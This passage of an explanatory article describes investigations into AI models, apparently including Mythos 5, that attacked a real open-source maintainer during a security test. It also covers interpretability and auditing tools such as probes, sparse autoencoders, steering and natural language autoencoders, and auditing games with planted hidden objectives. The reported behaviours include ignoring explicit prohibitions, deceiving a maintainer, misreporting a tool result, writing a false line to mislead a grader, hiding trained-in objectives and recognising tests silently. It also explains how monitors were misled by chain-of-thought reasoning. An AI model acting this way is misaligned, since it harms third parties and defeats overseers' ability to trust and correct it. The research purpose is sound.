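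The biased reasoning affected monitoring. Anthropic gave the transcripts to an offline monitor, a language model that reviews runs after the fact for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

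Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would be a mistake, because the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written down the harm it was causing. When the monitor was given the actions alone, it flagged nothing. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without it, and have a person review the cases where they disagree. The shop's programmer can make a similar comparison by reading the patch before the agent's explanation of it.

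Other defences would have done better. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The classifier that screens actions in the company's coding product would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal model's.

### The AI Security Institute's investigation

According to an AISI report quoted in Willison (2026), AISI ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges between 25 and 28 July 2026 and found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, all apparently without real-world harm. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, though Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that the cases belonged to a few connected behaviours. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's open-source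 project and deceive the person who maintains it into accepting the code. The internet access was deliberate, as Anthropic points out, so a badly configured network was not the cause.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI published their analysis on 23 October. They started new runs from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, after editing the summary that stood in for the earlier history. First they replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the people involved. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the scope of the test and that the attack would affect real people. They ran 25 copies at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, each for up to 50 turns with simulated replies. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the likely harm.

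With about four clarifications, Mythos 5's output stated more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12 percent). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

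Their measure of "continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. The edited summary also still listed the steps of the attack as the next things to do, so the model read its plan and a correction to it in the same document. Such a prohibition would normally come from the developer or user, which might give it more weight. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this last point but still find it worrying that the model sometimes ignored the prohibition, and that seems right.

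In the researchers' main comparison, six of the seven models often continued in situations where, if asked, they said that continuing would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the mismatch depends on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. The most common, which they list at 90 percent, was that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but plenty of human programmers keep such files. Another was that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Mythos 5 used more of these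 arguments than the other models, and all of the arguments favoured the conclusion that the situation was a simulation. They call this "motivated reasoning", probably driven by the wish to finish the task.

The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer really was a person and a poor argument for that conclusion would be easy to overlook. Their next experiment is more convincing. They questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, and it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed the tool results without seeing the reasoning. It found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence in six, and evidence for a link in one. New information therefore can't explain the trend. Anthropic had seen a similar drift in its own incident.

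The two investigations seem to disagree on one point. A single plain line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment, but 16 clarifications did not stop it in AISI's. This is probably partly because Anthropic put its line into the output immediately before the decision, while AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary. Mythos 5 had also gone further with its attack by AISI's branch point. If a reminder loses more than half its effect in three turns, an auditor who reports that "the model stops when told the target is real" should also report when she told it.

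Anthropic has since analysed AISI's incident as well. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

### Why newer models behave better

Reruns of an old transcript are a poor guide to how newer models behave, because the history contains another model's actions. Both organisations therefore also built simulated exercises from scratch.

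| Model | Any severely harmful action, Anthropic's exercise (percent) | Attempt to deliver malicious code, AISI's 100 scenarios (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 8 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 60 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0.3 |

The columns count different things, so only the rankings within each column are informative. Anthropic's figures include acts such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour. In both tests, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5.

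Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to training. It has been removing tasks that reward cheating and has added impossible tasks, which reward a model only if it accepts failure. It had early versions of these impossible tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but it released a version trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable. It now regards this as a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training and trained it further with more of these tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where a high score means severe bias, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

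Järviniemi and colleagues do not draw so strong a conclusion. The newer Claude models suspect much more often that they are in an alignment test, which checks whether they behave well, and that suspicion generally leads models not to attack. Mythos 5, however, raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models may have become better behaved or better at spotting the test, and AISI's results can't distinguish between these explanations. AISI's researchers also report that Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as their reason for not completing an attack, so a low attack rate for those models may partly reflect a lack of opportunity or skill.

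Anthropic has the better evidence that training helps, since it compared two versions of a model with the same starting point. But its scenarios were simulated too, so the extra training might have taught the model to recognise them. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was fake. So although recognising an alignment test can make a model look better, recognising a simulation can make it look worse than it would be in real use. GPT-6 Astra, for example, tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of AISI's runs, but in 89 percent it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

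Both organisations have a stake in the findings. Anthropic built the models, AISI ran the test that went wrong, and the two discussed their findings as they worked. Both also relied on Claude models to grade results. AISI couldn't say why Mythos 5's actions didn't match its answers, because that would take detailed knowledge of its training.

METR may be able to obtain that knowledge. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks from September, with an option to extend, and AISI is sharing its transcripts as well. METR does not appear to have published the results yet. Its October review of Anthropic's risk report, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, drew on that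 report alone. A METR study of 5 November concerns the use of AI in Anthropic's research and is separate from the incident investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

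## Looking inside the model

Reruns can show that the colleague's file affected the patch, but not how. The agent might have copied the line from the file, or it might have taken only the idea that the page count was wrong and worked out the fix itself. Deleting the file would make the patch rarer in both cases. To tell which happened, an auditor can examine what the model computed between reading the file and writing the line.

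Looking inside the model requires white-box access. The shop is unlikely to get this access because it rents its agent, but the developer has it, and anyone can have it for a model with public weights.

Most white-box tools read the residual stream, a list of several thousand numbers for each token. Each layer reads the list and adds its results to it. A tool takes the list, written h, at one token and one layer, and the auditor tries to work out what it represents. She normally starts with the tool that needs the fewest resources.

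### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates the probability that h has a chosen property:

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without the property, then adjust w and b until p is near 1 when the property is present and near 0 when it is absent. Suppose h had only three numbers, (1.5, 0.5, 1), and training had produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. The sum would be 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2, which gives p ≈ 0.88. A probe requires so little arithmetic that a developer can run it on every token a model processes.

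Probes this simple work better than many researchers expected. In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They tested it on collections of requests and jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safety training) that were absent from its training data. They also included harmless tasks with alarming text, such as listing synonyms for the words in a dangerous request. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.999.

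The usual mistake is to train a probe on something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to detect. In an early version of Smith and colleagues' data, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting question marks. Similarly, in the shop's case, if an auditor plants finished fixes for half the bugs and trains a probe to recognise copying, the probe may instead recognise the presence of a fix, whether or not the agent used it. She should include cases in which the agent opened a planted file but visibly solved the bug another way.

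A correct reading still shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes many such findings from 2016 to 2019 and urges caution about what they can prove.

Probes also stop working if developers train against them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains that if training penalises a model whenever a probe detects a useful concept, the model can keep the concept and represent it in a different direction. OpenAI's model similarly kept cheating after it had stopped writing about cheating.

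### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, the auditor has to know what she is looking for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a small network that breaks h into a large number of features, with only a few active at once, and then rebuilds h from them:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of f can be exactly zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

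‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

The first term measures how badly the features rebuild h. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some of Smith and colleagues' autoencoders had about 131,000 features for a single layer.

The auditor gets a list of active features and their strengths, but the features are unlabelled. A person or, more often now, another language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what they have in common. The resulting label may not cover everything that activates the feature. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might also respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and to text with no visible connection to God.

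Average scores can hide this problem. Suppose an autoencoder has 1,000 features. People can interpret 990 of them, each active on one token in 10,000, but nobody can interpret the other 10, each active on every second token. A developer could truthfully report that 99 percent of the features are interpretable. Yet an average token activates about 5 uninterpretable features and 0.1 interpretable ones, so about 98 percent of activations are unexplained. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting the score by how often each feature is active.

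Even then, a high score may have little to do with what the model learned. Adebayo's team had tested saliency maps on scrambled image classifiers, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applies the same idea to language models. In many settings, autoencoders scored similarly whether they were built from trained networks or from networks with random weights.

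Smith and colleagues tested whether the features were useful. They expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to handle unfamiliar requests better than a linear probe, which can use every number in h and so can more easily pick up accidental patterns. However, no single feature matched the probe, and a combination of around 20 features did nearly as well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Part of the reason is that the autoencoder discards information. A linear probe trained on ĥ instead of h scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar requests.

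The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the team had noticed the question marks by inspecting the autoencoders' features. If the team had missed them, the probe might have learned the wrong thing. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simpler methods can also find such flaws in data, and that adding autoencoders to a set of other methods brought no consistent gain. Autoencoders remain useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model that nobody has thought of testing. Once the auditor has a hypothesis, she is usually better off collecting examples and training a probe.

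### Patching and steering

Neither tool shows whether the information in h affects what the model does. To find out, researchers change h and watch the output.

In activation patching, an auditor runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an activation from one run to the matching place in the other, and measures how much the output changes. Suppose the shop's agent writes its line with probability 0.6 when the colleague's file is present and 0.2 when it is absent. The auditor copies the activation at the last token of the file into the run without the file. If the probability rises to 0.5, that one activation restores (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2), or 75 percent, of the file's effect.

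A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret. Later parts of the network may compensate for the change, a problem known as self-repair, so a component that matters can appear unimportant. The information may also be spread over several tokens or layers, so that no single patch carries enough of it.

Steering adds a direction v, multiplied by a chosen strength α, to the activations of a running model:

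h → h + αv

A common way to get v is to subtract the activations for one prompt from those for a matched prompt that differs in the concept of interest. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers computed a direction for "this is a test" and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. A single pair of prompts gave the best direction, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better.

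Neither the zero nor the 8 percent measures how the model would behave outside a test. The 8 percent depends on how strongly the researchers chose to steer, the steering removed only part of the awareness, and changing the activations can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the concept. An auditor should at least compare the result with steering along random directions of the same size, and check that the model still writes sensible text.

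Steering with some directions has no effect on behaviour. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help to predict whether steering with it will have an effect.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing estimates how features influence one another as a model produces a single output. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are features at particular tokens and whose arrows show the estimated strength of each influence. Anthropic used these graphs to find the two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku took to add 36 and 59.

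*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of a model's internal features to investigate a misreported result. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a simple sum with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model replied 491 and never mentioned the conflict, although it had been told to report results accurately. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question, and this early result influenced the reply more than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool. The model had worked out the sum before calling the tool and then used its own answer.

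The shop's auditor wants this sort of account because it would show whether the patch came from the file or from the analysis of the crash. But the arrows are based on gradients, so, like saliency maps, they may be wrong about the effects of large changes. The graph can also include only features that an autoencoder has learned. She should treat an important arrow as a prediction and test it by patching or steering.

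### Activation oracles

All these methods give the auditor numbers or diagrams to interpret, whereas an activation oracle answers questions in words. It is a language model that takes an activation along with a question such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answer. For example, they might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations during the conversation, and train the oracle to name the topic from those activations alone.

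Known answers are available only for fairly simple properties, so an auditor who asks whether a model intends to deceive its user has to hope that the oracle's training carries over to that question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that small changes in a question's wording moved their scores by up to 10 percent, and that the oracles confidently made things up. When asked why a model had answered a request about electronic locks as it did, one oracle said that users had chosen a certain brand name because it was memorable, which had nothing to do with the request.

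The oracle can also guess an answer from the question itself. If the auditor asks "Did the agent copy this?", a yes may be based more on the question than on the activation.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question. It consists of two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The activation verbalizer receives h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Researchers put h, suitably scaled, in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and the verbalizer continues from there as any language model would.
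- The activation reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild h. It is a shortened copy that ends at the layer from which h came.

Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with h as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher the closer the reconstruction from its text is to h. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

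A raw copy of the model can't do this. It has never received an activation from its own middle layers as input, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This alone brought the fraction to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

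The descriptions can lead an investigator to causes she would not have thought of. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the verbalizer's text mentioned Russian well before the user's message reached the word "vodka". The researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. This made them suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English and left the answers in the original language. They looked for such data and found it, so their explanation no longer depended on the verbalizer's text being accurate.

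The method requires a lot of computation. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so describing a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens, and the researchers consider anything much longer impractical. Agents routinely produce longer transcripts, so somebody must choose which parts to read. The Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts at a layer with a single linear map, needs less computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate results in a model's reasoning, though it produces individual words rather than sentences.

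### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a sentence true

The training rewards text from which the reconstructor can rebuild h, whether or not that text is true. For example, a verbalizer could swap the words "real" and "simulated" wherever they occur, and the reconstructor could swap them back before processing the text. ĥ and the error would stay the same, but every statement about whether the model represents its environment as real would be reversed.

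Nothing suggests that such a swap has happened. Both modules start with the ordinary meanings of words, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its initial way of writing. But this means that whatever accuracy the descriptions have comes largely from the starting point and much less from the reconstruction score. The starting point is also weakest on what an auditor most needs to know, which is what the model is thinking, because Opus 4.5 could see the text it summarised but could only imagine another model's thoughts.

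A false sentence can also remain for more ordinary reasons. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the passage didn't mention. The name probably helped the reconstructor anyway, because it points to roughly the right region of activations. Other sentences may not help the reconstructor at all, but remain because nothing removes them. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may infer something plausible from h and report it as though h had contained it.

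To check for these problems, the researchers removed single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the results for individual claims were too noisy to show which were false. Claims about the general theme were true more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also true more often than those that didn't, though a verbalizer with a consistent bias would repeat its mistakes too.

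They also looked for a hidden code between the modules by shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them or translating them into French before reconstruction. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information was mostly in the meaning rather than the exact wording. This is good evidence against a hidden code, but the test wouldn't expose a consistent falsehood, because a false claim can survive all three changes.

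The most direct evidence comes from the training curves. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more informative on tests with known answers, but the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat. Some of the gains were modest, such as a rise from 83 to 86 percent on a classification test. The rate of false claims should have fallen if better reconstruction made individual sentences true.

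These checks all test claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can look up. To test claims about the model's own state, the researchers edited the description and observed the effect on the model. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbalizer's text at the point where the system prompt described the reward, changed "reward" to "penalty", ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering in a random direction had less effect. Since the edit didn't name any number, the description had evidently captured something that influenced the choice. However, the setup is fragile, and the original behaviour did not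 appear in Anthropic's public service.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises users to look for themes and to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. A method is more independent the less it shares with the verbalizer, and a behavioural test shares much less than sparse autoencoder features do. Those features generally agree with the verbalizer's descriptions, but they come from the same activations through a similar training objective, and a language model usually names them.

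Suppose the verbalizer's text just before the shop's patch reads "reusing a known fix from another file". The auditor first checks the logs to see whether the agent opened the file. Then she rewrites the colleague's fix in a clumsy but equivalent form:

`end = total if start + size > total else start + size`

She reruns the agent from the point before it opens the file. If most of the new patches use the clumsy form, the agent is copying. If they go back to the neat one-liner, it more likely took only a hint, or nothing, from the file. She probably wouldn't have thought of this test without the description, but its result doesn't depend on whether the description was true.

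Some claims cannot be tested this way. In one training task, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview used a macro although its instructions prohibited them, and wrote a line stating that it had used none. The verbalizer's text described the line as a way to mislead a grader. Anyone can confirm from the script that the line is false, but the only evidence that the model intended to mislead is the verbalizer's text and the lack of another obvious use for the line.

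### Tests that models recognise without saying so

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without mentioning it. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a grader read the descriptions. They counted the model as aware of the test if the grader found clear signs of awareness in any of the 50.

| Material | Transcripts with signs of test awareness |
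| --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems | 26 percent |
| Coding tasks that tempt the model to do damage | 16 percent |
| Anthropic employees' own coding sessions | 4 percent |
| Ordinary use of Claude.ai | Under 1 percent |

In the tasks that tempted the model to do damage, it never wrote that it suspected a test. The measure exceeded 5 percent in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's text expressed no suspicion of being tested. In a scenario where the model could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, one description included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

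The percentages depend heavily on the choice of 50 tokens. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 percent of descriptions at random, about 40 percent of transcripts would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). The actual error rate must be far smaller, because the percentages for real use are low. The 4 percent comes from 2 of 50 sessions, both of which were in fact about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 14 percent. An evaluation at 6 percent therefore doesn't clearly differ from the employees' sessions, though those at 16 and 26 percent do.

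Nobody can directly confirm whether the model took a scenario for a test, so the researchers changed things that should make this more or less likely and checked whether the measure changed to match. The measure was higher on evaluations than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away, on all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning an exam question on chemistry into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same on each, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

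Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that the measure tracks something like test awareness. The comparison with real use would be weak evidence on its own, because tests and real conversations also differ in style, and a verbalizer might respond to the style. Steering largely removes that concern because it keeps the prompt the same. Astral Codex Ten reports that in a later model, Mythos, Anthropic's separate probe for the same concept detected awareness in 8 to 17 percent of cases, so the two methods' results are at least in the same range.

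The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail scenario, it was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. One reason is that the responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage. But even the descriptions of tokens right beside such a statement showed no sign of the suspicion. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

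This measure helps an auditor decide how far to trust a clean record, which she couldn't judge as well from the outputs alone. If a model passes a thousand tests and the measure is near zero, she can be somewhat more confident that the tests resemble real use. If the measure shows awareness in 26 percent of the tests, she can examine the other 74 percent separately. She can also make the tests more realistic or steer against the awareness, then see whether the record stays clean.

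### Hopes and doubts since 2025

In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped for something like a medical scan for AI models that would reveal a wide range of faults before release. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's target was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei based his case on the rapid progress of the preceding years, when researchers had gone from studying toy networks to extracting millions of features from a commercial model.

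Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, took a different view that year. He told Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the project, a deep and reliable understanding of what models are thinking, was probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as seeing no realistic prospect of understanding the "complexities and messiness" of models well enough to give robust guarantees. He still expected partial understanding to be useful.

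His team accordingly announced in December 2025 that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and would judge its methods by whether they solve a concrete, measurable problem, such as finding a hidden goal that others have planted. It tries the simplest methods first, including reading the chain of thought. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuild activations, but learned little about how useful the autoencoders were until they compared them with probes on a real task.

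Critics thought this would narrow the field too much. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would prove useful within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* cites natural language autoencoders as an example of the danger, because they don't reveal which part of an activation produced a description and can make up the thoughts that an auditor wants to monitor. Both objections are correct, but the Russian replies show what such a tool can do when someone checks its output, and a team that waited for a complete theory would still have the faulty data.

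The ambitious programme also got unexpected support in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued that single neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. He reinterpreted a neuron that responds to both fox faces and car fronts, which had been a standard example of a neuron with no coherent meaning, as a detector of pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. In 2023 he had managed 1.7 percent. A preliminary audit of the newer Qwen3-32B gave roughly 90 percent.

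The 70 percent figure comes from a sample of 500, so its margin of error is only about four points either way. The blogger Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the old and new figures don't measure the same thing. Nanda objects that knowing a neuron's main function doesn't rule out others. A neuron that detects pointed shapes might have a second function in combination with some unrelated neuron. A claim that something is absent from a network has to cover every such combination, and 300,000 neurons form about 45 billion pairs alone. Cammarata's result makes a model's past decisions easier to explain, but so far it does little to prove that the model will never behave in a particular way.

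Anthropic has moved towards Nanda's position. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into parts. One reason for the change is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did. Another reason is that people investigating real incidents need to know what a model was representing when it acted. Anthropic needed to know this after its models attacked outside organisations.

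Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Anthropic acknowledged in May that natural language autoencoders are still too expensive to do this on a large scale during training. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Goodfire, will place researchers inside the company to analyse its models' internals and monitor training runs.

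Nanda's forecast has held up better so far. No laboratory offers the guarantees he thought unrealistic, and the company with the most ambitious target has stopped making complete explanation its main aim. Amodei was right that the tools would quickly become useful on commercial models. Researchers have already used them to trace strange behaviour to its source and to expose tests that weren't measuring what they seemed to. His target still has a year to run, but the tools are far from meeting the "reliably" and "most" in it. Auditors using natural language autoencoders found a planted motive in at most 15 percent of attempts when they didn't have the model's training data. For now, an auditor can use these tools to decide where to look, provided that she has another way to check the results.

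## Measuring audit tools on models with planted faults

If an auditor finds nothing wrong with the shop's agent, the agent may have no faults, or her tools may have missed one. She can't tell which from the audit, because nobody has a list of the agent's real faults to compare with her report. Researchers need models with known faults to score an audit method, so they plant the faults themselves.

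In an auditing game, a red team trains a fault into a model and keeps it secret. A blue team gets the model, some tools and a deadline, and reports what it thinks is wrong. The detection rate is the share of planted faults that auditors find, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound models they wrongly report as faulty. Judging an audit that finds no faults requires both rates, but most games so far have measured only the detection rate.

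### A model trained to please its grader

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports an auditing game played on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that scores answers by imitating human judgement. Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favour them, so this is good evidence that Haiku had learned a general objective of pleasing the reward model rather than 47 separate habits. Anthropic also trained Haiku never to admit that it had this objective.

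Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Their access to the model varied, and three could also search a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams that could search the sample succeeded.

The successful teams all found the small part of the data that described the reward-model errors. They could then read the full list there or ask the model what it knew about the subject. One researcher on the fastest team found the data in 90 minutes by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", checking which sparse autoencoder features activated, and finding one that responded to text about reward-model errors.

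Using the same sentence as a query, Anthropic found the documents equally well with an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, which weakened the initial impression that the autoencoder had extracted a secret from the model. The autoencoder did better when Anthropic started from an omelette recipe in which the model had included chocolate without explanation. The search returned only other recipes, but some features active while the model wrote the recipe represented reward-model errors. Anthropic switched those features on and off and confirmed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

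One model and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. A fault that arises naturally also might not have a small set of documents that explains it.

### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive, and they can play each game only once because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with an AI investigator and gives it 56 models to examine, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The shop would worry most about a model that hard-codes the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible and presents this as a complete solution.

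All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and the other set on 40,000 invented documents reporting that PRISM-4 behaves this way.

Many of the models then confessed their hidden behaviour when questioned. To stop this, the researchers used an automated attacker to draw out confessions and another model to rewrite the replies without them. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten replies and trained others with a method called KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid. In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, document-trained models confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9 percent.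 After KTO, the rates were about 2 and 1 percent, respectively.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if another model judges any of them correct. Each configuration has 896 runs, 16 for each model.

Three of the tools change how the investigator samples text from the model. Prefilling forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue raw text outside any chat. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the results. Another tool gives the investigator transcripts from Petri, an automated tester.

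| Extra tool | Successful runs (percent) |
| --- | --- |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The March post reported about 37 percent for the investigator with no extra tool and over 50 percent for the best tools. The researchers later found a fault they hadn't planted. In about a fifth of the transcripts they scanned, the model finished its reply and then invented the user's next message. Nearly all of these came from KTO-trained models, because about 11 percent of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply belonged. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The table gives the new results, in which scaffolded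 black-box tools still score highest.

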